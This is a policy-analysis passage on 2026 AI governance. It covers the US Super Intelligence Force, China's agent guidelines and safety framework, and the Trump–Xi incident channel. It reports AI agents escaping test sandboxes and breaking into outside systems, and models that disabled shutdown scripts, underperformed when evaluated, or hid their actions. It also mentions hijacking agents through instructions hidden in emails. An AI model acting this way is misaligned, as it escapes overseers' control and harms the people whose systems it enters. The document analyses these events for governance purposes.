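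It is hard to tell whether AI affected the election result. The Korea Times described AI in September as a political liability, because many voters opposed new data centres or worried about jobs and their children's education. Democrats also tried to use the break-ins and the industry's warnings. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said that Amodei's essay amounted to admitting reckless driving and that Trump had "nodded off". Trump blamed the losses on Republican candidates, the war with Iran, gasoline prices and Israel, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). He has obvious reasons to leave out his own policies, so his list is weak evidence. If AI did lose Republicans votes, escaped agents probably mattered less than data centres and jobs, because voters encountered those issues in their own towns.

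### The Super Intelligence Force at work

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of essential services and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

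The Force's leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a "failure to take responsibility", which was sterner than anything Trump had said to the industry that autumn. But the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Stan reports that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

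The Force also created three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. It asked for a study of AI's risks in three areas: cybersecurity and essential services, biological and other dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". The third covers the kind of failure that happened in July. David Sacks, who helped stop the May version of the executive order on testing, will lead the study, according to CNA. If someone with his record recommended binding rules, Trump would find it hard to blame the recommendation on people he considers alarmists.

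On 3 December Force members met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly.
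- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

These commitments are more specific than the one-page accord, and the controls on access to computer systems respond directly to the summer's break-ins. However, the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors might check. They will also coordinate the work through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The timetable includes no penalty for missing a date.

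At the same meeting, officials and companies tried to calm newer fears about AI companies' discoveries that could weaken the encryption protecting much of the internet. They repeated the government's view that these discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Meanwhile, American agencies and large technology companies were urging everyone to move quickly to stronger encryption. As with Mythos, a demonstration of what AI could do led officials to work on defence.

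The Force may leave much of the enforcement to the industry. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel brokers, and the law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it. An AI version could have similar power only if Congress passed a law requiring companies to join, because otherwise a company that disliked a decision could leave.

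### The administration's case

Trump's main argument against regulation is that it would give China the lead, and he was making it well before the break-ins. In November 2025 he warned that China could "easily catch" the United States if state laws slowed American companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). That same month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told him in the Oval Office that a patchwork of state laws could lose the United States the AI race. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so it stood to gain a lot if Trump believed him.

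Clayton put the case more carefully on 30 September, saying that it would be unwise for the United States to back away from AI while other countries developed it, and that existing laws on consumer protection and product liability could deal with its harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes him comparing AI with aviation, where he said the country had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". Vice President Vance found it strange that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse", presumably meaning that they would use the rules to their own advantage.

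The argument about China is strong against a long pause by American companies alone, because Chinese developers would not have to stop and already had capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3. In the spring, Amodei thought Chinese companies were six to twelve months behind, so a year's pause could have used up the whole lead. By the same estimate, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have used up 4 to 8 percent of it.

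That argument is much weaker against incident reports or audits, which would take little of a company's time. Trump was also wrong to tell *60 Minutes* that China has no such restrictions, though its 2023 rules on generative AI mostly cover what chatbots may say. Clayton's example does not help him either, because the federal government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since the 1920s, and airlines cannot opt out. Vance's suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford paperwork that might ruin a small one. But lawmakers can limit a rule to the largest developers, as California did in SB 53.

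### Why the companies gave up more

The companies had more to fear from the next accident. Bonta alleges that some of OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of the company's own critical systems. A more destructive escape could have lost OpenAI its customers or secrets, or brought a much larger lawsuit. The companies could see that a pause would reduce that danger, which is the condition for restraint in Tan's model of an AI race. But Trump seemed to believe that American restraint would mainly help China.

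Pausing was also easier for a company than for the government. A few executives could order a pause, describe it in a blog post and end it two weeks later. The government would have had to decide which models to stop and for how long, then defend the decision to investors and everyone else profiting from AI. No group of voters had suffered enough from the break-ins to demand that it act. The companies' pauses may even have made regulation seem less urgent, because officials had little reason to force OpenAI to stop something it had already stopped.

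Yet in June the same administration had accepted costly export controls over a flaw in Fable's safeguards that had not hurt anyone. Those controls were meant to address fears of foreign hackers. In July the danger came from inside an American laboratory, and a ban on foreign users would not have stopped agents from escaping during a test.

The lack of a suitable power is only part of the explanation. Trump could have tried to use the Defense Production Act to require companies to report escapes, as Biden had done with safety tests, but that would have meant restoring part of an order he had revoked. He did not try this even after reports that agents had been probing American government websites, though one might have expected officials to worry more about that than about an attack on a private company.

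## AI agents out of control: the Chinese response, March–November 2026

Chinese regulators had to deal with AI agents months before OpenAI's agents escaped. In March 2026 OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, became a craze in China. It runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files, send messages and operate other programs. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) describes the craze as short-lived but sees it as a sign that even Chinese people without technical training are willing to experiment with agents.

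Regulators restricted OpenClaw in banks and other sensitive sectors but left most of the public free to use it. An agent like OpenClaw needs access to accounts and files to be useful, but that access also lets it leak or delete them. Strangers can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. A bank would have good reason to keep such a program off its computers even if nobody there worried about AI escaping human control. The restrictions probably caused little disruption, since few banks could have come to depend on such a new tool.

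### The May guidelines

In May the CAC, the economic planning ministry and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* lists the security risks named in the guidelines: data poisoning (corrupting the information an AI system learns from or consults), manipulation of algorithms, software weaknesses, and "operational loss of control".

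The guidelines tell developers to get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stepping in, blocking the action and recovering from it. For example, if a company asks an agent to tidy its files and the agent starts deleting customer records, the developer should be able to detect this, stop the agent and restore the records. According to Outlook India, users should also know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

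This is a much smaller danger than an AI that disempowers humanity, but it is the kind of failure that happened in July. The guidelines also have two weaknesses. A regulator can't easily punish a company for failing to "improve" an ability when nobody has said how good it must be. And people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so many will approve whatever the agent proposes without reading it.

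The guidelines appeared a month after Anthropic announced Mythos and two months before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot explain them. OpenClaw is a more likely influence, though the ministries may have started work on the guidelines before it became a craze.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had not attended before. He called for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for laws, regulations and "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). Near the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing so fast, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on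 AI Governance from China* (2026).

Reuters considered these Xi's clearest remarks on AI safety so far, according to Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*. But he had asked the Politburo for the same measures (monitoring, early warning and emergency response) 15 months earlier, in April 2025. He was also not reacting to the escape of OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI had not yet realized that they were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in.

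Xi spent more of the speech on spreading AI than on containing it. He called the present a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing, and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created, had launched the previous day with 29 member countries. He also criticized "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials usually use about American export controls.

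Open-source AI seems hard to combine with human control, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion recorded that week, Aqib Zakaria suggested that Chinese officials see no contradiction because they think of AI as they think of the internet, as something they want everywhere, with good cybersecurity. That approach is reasonable for a technology whose faults can be repaired after release, but it works less well for a model that could help thousands of strangers break into computers in its first week.

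Zakaria also thought that the government had no system for spotting an unusually dangerous model before its release. His colleague Irene Zhang accepted that regulators do not formally test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but she doubted that the CAC, which is in close contact with the companies, would be taken by surprise. Lily Ottinger, who had talked to Chinese researchers, had the impression that they would make their models as safe as the law required but no safer. If she is right, the details of Chinese rules matter more than developers' beliefs.

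### An American accident in the Chinese press

State media reported OpenAI's failure as a real danger. On 3 August, Legal Daily's *OpenAI模型失控敲响网络安全警钟* ("OpenAI's loss of control of its models sounds a cybersecurity alarm", 2026) described the attack step by step. It cited experts who said AI safety legislation was urgent because no country had rules for agents that escape and attack other systems.

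The story was easy to publish because the company at fault was American. It also made Chinese developers look good, because Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Legal Daily complained that many popular AI products could not stop a real attack but hindered people investigating one. Readers could conclude that China needed both stricter laws and more open-weight models, which was close to what Xi had asked for.

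Officials soon began to describe the same danger. At a United Nations meeting in August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Beijing had put off a general AI law after ChatGPT appeared, so this was a change of tone, though a government can research a law for years. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software), evade safety limits, and attack real systems outside, all of which OpenAI's agents had done in July.

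### Chen Yixin's September article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a longer warning on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. He listed six major risks from AI, the first being that it was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen feared that "hostile forces" would use AI to invent political rumors and turn people against each other cheaply and on a large scale.

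In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement, which could spread quickly and cause chaos before anyone could correct it. This danger is serious for any government, but greater for one in which a few words from the leader can redirect every ministry.

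Chen's second concern was hacking. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what attackers could do, and warned that such models put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. He also wrote about foreign spying and the use of AI in war. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* also reports his complaint that countries ahead in AI might use national security as an excuse to restrict technology and monopolize industry standards.

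His worry about leaks had some basis. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of passing its users' requests on to Claude, including Chinese military surveillance images and confidential material from Chinese technology companies. In July, China's industry ministry had also reported finding security risks in some versions of Claude Code.

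In nearly all of these cases, the danger is that a person or a foreign state uses AI against the party. An agent acting without human direction fits the list poorly. Chen proposed more party control over AI and stricter government supervision, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks set up quickly. Such a system might also catch an escaping agent, but his reasons for wanting it had more to do with rumors, spies and foreign hackers.

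Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, took the article as a message to both foreign rivals and Chinese companies before Xi's meeting with Trump later that month. He thought that Beijing was approaching the talks as a rival and would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement on safety. The timing makes his reading plausible, but it also makes the article a poor guide to everything Chinese officials think, because a minister writing just before a negotiation has reasons to sound firm.

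### Version 3.0 of the safety framework

The day after Chen's article, a different part of the government published a document much closer to American worries about loss of control. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies.

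Earlier versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* treated loss of control as a future possibility. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", as models learn, optimize and improve themselves, and that people should watch for the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This process, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Western observers underestimate how far Chinese work on it has progressed, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms.

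The framework also shows clear traces of the summer's incidents. A section on models that behave unexpectedly describes three cases taken from industry reports:

- Some models refused to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish a task.
- Some realized that they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Some used flaws in a test environment to break out and enter real systems, because they wanted better scores.

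The third case is an accurate summary of the attack on Hugging Face, but the drafters do not name OpenAI or any other company. In a later section, they warn that an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack other systems, and that a severe case could cause a large cyber incident without warning. A new appendix is entirely about managing the risks of agents.

Xi's speech also had an effect. Less than two months later, the drafters referred to the four "questions of our times" he had posed in Shanghai and copied his sentence about monitoring, early warning and emergency response into the principle on preventing loss of control. This suggests that even a vague sentence from Xi helps officials who want to work on a danger, because they can quote it.

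The framework acknowledges that people can weaken or remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that developers cannot send a repair to every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect their safeguards. But the framework consists of recommendations, and its opening principles make innovation in AI the first priority. Its list of risks even includes countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Officials could cite that passage to blame America, or the appendix to argue for stricter tests of Chinese agents.

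By mid-September, China had begun to draft a stronger measure, a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could fix the main weakness of the May guidelines by stating what an agent must be able to do before a company may sell it. How much it restrains companies will depend on how strict those requirements are and whether they cover agents used only internally. If the standard exempts internal use, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI do, it would not cover escapes like OpenAI's, which happened during an internal test.

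### Kimi K3 and the WeChat worm

Two incidents with closer ties to China gave Chinese officials less reason to talk. In August Frontier Security, an American research company, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox developed by Britain's AI Security Institute. UDN's *月之暗面AI模型突破測試沙盒 引發資安風險疑慮* says the model found a shortcut to information outside the test environment. Frontier Security warned that other capable models with similar permissions might do the same, and that criminals could exploit K3 because anyone can use it.

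This was less serious than the July attack. Frontier Security did not report that K3 had broken into another organization's systems, and K3 may have found a hole in the test only because the test was badly sealed. Still, K3 had done the first thing on Wang Lihong's list, and the case weakens the argument that loss of control is a problem only for more advanced American companies. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, had wondered whether Chinese AI was good enough to run into such risks, and said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already co-written a paper that described the behavior of agents as potentially "untrustworthy".

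Moonshot did not respond to Reuters, whose reports on the test quote no Chinese regulator. Yang's *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*, published by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, covered the wave of escapes and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Moonshot. One article does not prove that Chinese media avoided the subject, and it may have appeared before Frontier Security's announcement. But the omission contrasts with Legal Daily's detailed account of OpenAI's failure, as one would expect from a press that the party controls. Wang's warning, made after the K3 test, was worded broadly enough to cover Chinese models, but officials did not say in public that they had Moonshot in mind.

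In early September a small team of programmers in California announced that they had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. They did not release it, but said it could easily compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app most Chinese people use for messages and payments.

A working attack on WeChat would be close to Chen's worst case, since it could disrupt payments and spread false messages from accounts that people trust. Chen had written that AI had sharply reduced the skill and money needed for a cyberattack, and a small team had just shown this with China's most important app. But AFP's report, carried by Gulf News, quotes no Chinese official on the worm. It quotes Xie Zongbo, a 42-year-old in Shanghai, who thought the news might be "a good thing" because someone could now repair the flaw. The demonstration had no victims, and Xie concluded, as people usually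 do after a near miss, that the system had worked.

### The charge of "fearmongering"

The day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei published a call for slower AI development, which Chinese state media treated as a trick. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that said Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were supporting a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to keep America dominant. The Global Times, another party newspaper, called their support a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

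There were grounds for the suspicion. Amodei had proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. He also said that pacing AI worldwide would "require cooperation with China", but China Daily objected that the Americans were drafting the rules before deciding who would take part. When asked about a slowdown, Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that "frankly I want to keep it that way". Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worried that "'security' may be used as a tool" to restrict its technology. Several years of American controls on AI chips had given Chinese officials reason to suspect this.

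In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. This objection is about who sets the pace, and China could hold it while believing everything Amodei said about the danger.

Guo seemed to hold both views. A day after his remark about fearmongering, he said that AI's speed made it important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control", and cited the new framework as evidence of China's work, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Even the Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. The Foreign Ministry had rejected an American plan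 and American motives without rejecting the idea that AI could escape control.

### Were the incidents a warning or an excuse?

Beijing may already have been preparing for agents to go wrong when the foreign incidents sped up that work. Or the incidents may mainly have given officials new language to use against American companies. The order of events helps to show which explanation fits better.

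| Chinese step, 2026 | Level of response | Before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on OpenClaw, from March | Binding, but only in sensitive sectors | Yes |
| Guidelines on agents, May | Between a statement and a binding rule | Yes |
| Xi's speech, 17 July | Statement | Yes |
| Warnings by Wang and Chen, September | Statement | No |
| Framework 3.0, 14 September | Recommendations | No, but two earlier versions did |
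| Mandatory standard for agents, in drafting | Binding rule, if adopted | Unclear |

The first three steps are good evidence of preparation, and Sheehan and Singer had described growing official concern about loss of control as early as October 2025. The evidence that the incidents made Beijing act sooner is weaker, because TC260 had released a version of its framework every September since 2024 and the third arrived on schedule. The incidents probably affected the framework's content more than its timing.

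Tse told AFP that jumps in AI's abilities, the automation of AI development and "high-profile incidents acting as 'warning shots'" had all moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities. Sun said that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks", which gave them more reason to cooperate. Both men want that cooperation, so they might see more progress than there is. Kevin Xu, who founded an American technology hedge fund, also thought that the cyber risk from unsupervised agents "would rank very high" among the Chinese government's concerns. He added that such worries do not go viral in China as they do in America, so outsiders may underestimate them.

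The second reading fits Chen's article and the editorials well, but it does not explain why regulators wrote guidelines for Chinese developers in May, or why TC260 left OpenAI's name out of a passage that plainly describes its agents. The two readings may be true of different officials. The CAC and its standards committee have to regulate Chinese agents, and they used the American failures as examples of what to prevent. The Ministry of State Security looks for foreign threats, and it identified Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats. Propagandists and diplomats wanted to discredit a plan they thought would hold China back.

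None of these steps had yet made China give up or delay an AI capability that it wanted. Tse says Beijing sees AI much as it sees "electricity or the automobile", as something very useful that regulation can manage. Officials were still pushing companies to use AI in every industry. Chinese companies did hold back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, but that delay was mostly about what chatbots might say, and it affected products that were well behind ChatGPT.

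Kimi K3 was a better test of whether the Chinese government was worried about sandbox escapes or saw them only as a way to embarrass America. It would ignore an escape by a Chinese model if it only wanted to embarrass America, but if it was worried, it would at least want to know what had happened. The CAC may have questioned Moonshot in private, but it would have been too late to do much about K3 itself, because anyone could already have downloaded a copy.

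## The Trump–Xi summits and the AI incident channel, 2024–2026

In mid-September 2026 a Chinese spokesman dismissed American calls for slower AI development as fearmongering. Eleven days later Xi Jinping was in Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other's governments of serious AI incidents. By early December the channel did not seem to have been set up.

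### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. China's State Council called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". SecurityWeek reported that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and that Beijing protested against American restrictions. According to China-US Focus, the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

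According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks and treated AI as a security problem. China, by contrast, seemed to treat the talks more like its earlier climate talks with the United States, as one way to steady the whole relationship.

That November, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and they agreed on no way to verify it. But both included the agreement in their published accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the other's words back to it.

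### Beijing, May 2026

At first, the Trump administration had no interest in continuing the talks. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President Vance and other officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. He thinks Claude Mythos changed their minds by convincing them that dangerous abilities already existed.

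After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not say when the talks would be held or what they would cover.

Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk as the summit began that he believed the Americans were the ones pushing the subject, though he had no inside information. He had heard that some Chinese officials played Mythos down as one more cyber problem, while others seemed "pretty shook". He had "very low expectations" of a hotline and thought technical talks about testing models would be more useful.

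When Reuters reported in July that AI talks were planned, Chinese commentators wrote that the United States wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

### Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials worked on the channel the weekend before Xi's visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The discussion was part of wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

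The two governments then published separate accounts of what their leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
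| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The only open disagreement was over what to call AI. Trump had begun calling it "super intelligence" only days earlier, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026) reports that the Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence" throughout. The name matters little, but two governments that give different accounts of whether they agreed on it may find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident.

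The two governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Three days after the summit, Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

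AI was a small part of the summit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The ministry said separately that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent disrupted a military network, officers might need that arrangement more than the AI channel.

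### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech earlier in November, Bessent described what he wanted from the next stage. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command and "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This is close to what Sheehan had recommended in May. Sheehan had also pointed out that someone who learns how to test a model for a dangerous ability may learn something about how to build that ability. He thought the two sides could still share fairly general information. American officials would have a self-interested reason to do so, because Chinese companies did much less testing of this kind and their models could also be used against Americans.

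Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes two versions of the limit from him: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

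The second version is much weaker, because a general could satisfy it by approving an invasion in the morning, even if software chose every target for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not explained which version it meant. The first version would be a real sacrifice for the Chinese military, which has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

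China's account does not confirm either version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July. The report does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's view, not as something Trump agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included the military agreement.

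Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Chinese officials often leave things out of their summaries. But both governments' accounts included the 2024 nuclear statement, while this broader promise rests on a television interview in which an American official presented it as one of the trip's main achievements. On the scale of responses, it is a statement that only one government has made so far.

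### Did the dialogue meet?

By early December, neither government had publicly reported a November session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or they may be counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a channel for notifying each other, and that its scope was still unclear. That sounds less definite than the September texts.

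Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. The United States has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, so progress on AI at the summit is more likely to come from a private meeting than from the joint statement.

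### What a working channel needs

The AI incident channel is supposed to let Washington explain an accident before China retaliates. For example, if an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide whether it was an act of war. A scholar at Tsinghua University quoted by aisafetychina has warned that a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack.

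Before Washington could tell Beijing that an American AI system had caused an incident, it would have to know this itself. In July 2026, OpenAI did not realize that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the agents' last recorded action. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could not have told Beijing during that week that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, even with a good telephone line.

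Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, treat this lack of information as the main problem in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the White House accord does not require it either. Some states have passed reporting laws, so officials in New York could learn of an accident before the president does. The Commerce Department's testing centre could help check what companies report, but its budget is small.

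China has the opposite problem. Its government can order a company to hand over almost anything, and Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC and the economic planning ministry have sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But several ministries share responsibility for AI, and some lack the expertise to evaluate a frontier model. Many of the people who could evaluate one work at private institutes, which cannot demand a company's records. Lee and Hedlin want China to combine this authority and expertise, perhaps through a review like the one Trump has assigned to his Super Intelligence Force.

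Even with good information, officials need to know what to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. A broad definition would fill the channel with reports of routine hacking, which both governments do to each other without admitting it. The most useful definition would probably start with accidents, such as an agent that gets into another country's systems without orders. Lee and Hedlin suggest borrowing from a framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, with red models held back until someone has reviewed them. That could help the two governments decide which models deserve attention, but they would still have to agree on which events to report.

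The channel also needs someone on each side to answer it. Bessent negotiated it, but Emil Michael of the Defense Department runs the American committee on incident reporting. In China, the Foreign Ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security could all claim the job. A diplomat who needs permission from all three to speak will be of little use in the first hours of a crisis.

The hardest requirement is giving governments a reason to be candid. A government that reports an accident reveals what its models can do, and may invite sanctions or demands for compensation. Other countries detected the fallout from Chernobyl within days, but a government can deny a computer break-in for years. Reporting an accident would be worth the embarrassment mainly if silence might lead to retaliation, so the channel is more useful for large accidents than for small ones.

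China and the United States began talks on military safety at sea in 1998. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend using those talks as a model for AI. They conclude that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

China cancelled a round of the same talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. Beijing has tended to cut off contact to show displeasure, so it could also stop responding on an AI channel during the kind of crisis the channel is meant for.

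### Chip controls and "globalist regulation"

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American AI chips in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but chips did not appear in China's account of the meeting.

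At the APEC summit, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". He conceded that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

The United States and China can cooperate on AI while competing because cooperation has required so little of them. A government can promise to report accidents without delaying any model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks American confidence helped, since Trump felt the United States was far enough ahead to approve the talks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

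MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend keeping it this way. They want modest technical exchanges about shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable models, and would leave out export controls and open-source policy. Leaving them out would protect the talks from the chip dispute, but it would also exclude some of the policies that matter most, since an agreement about dangerous open-weight models would have to deal with open-source policy.

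### Fear of AI or better relations?

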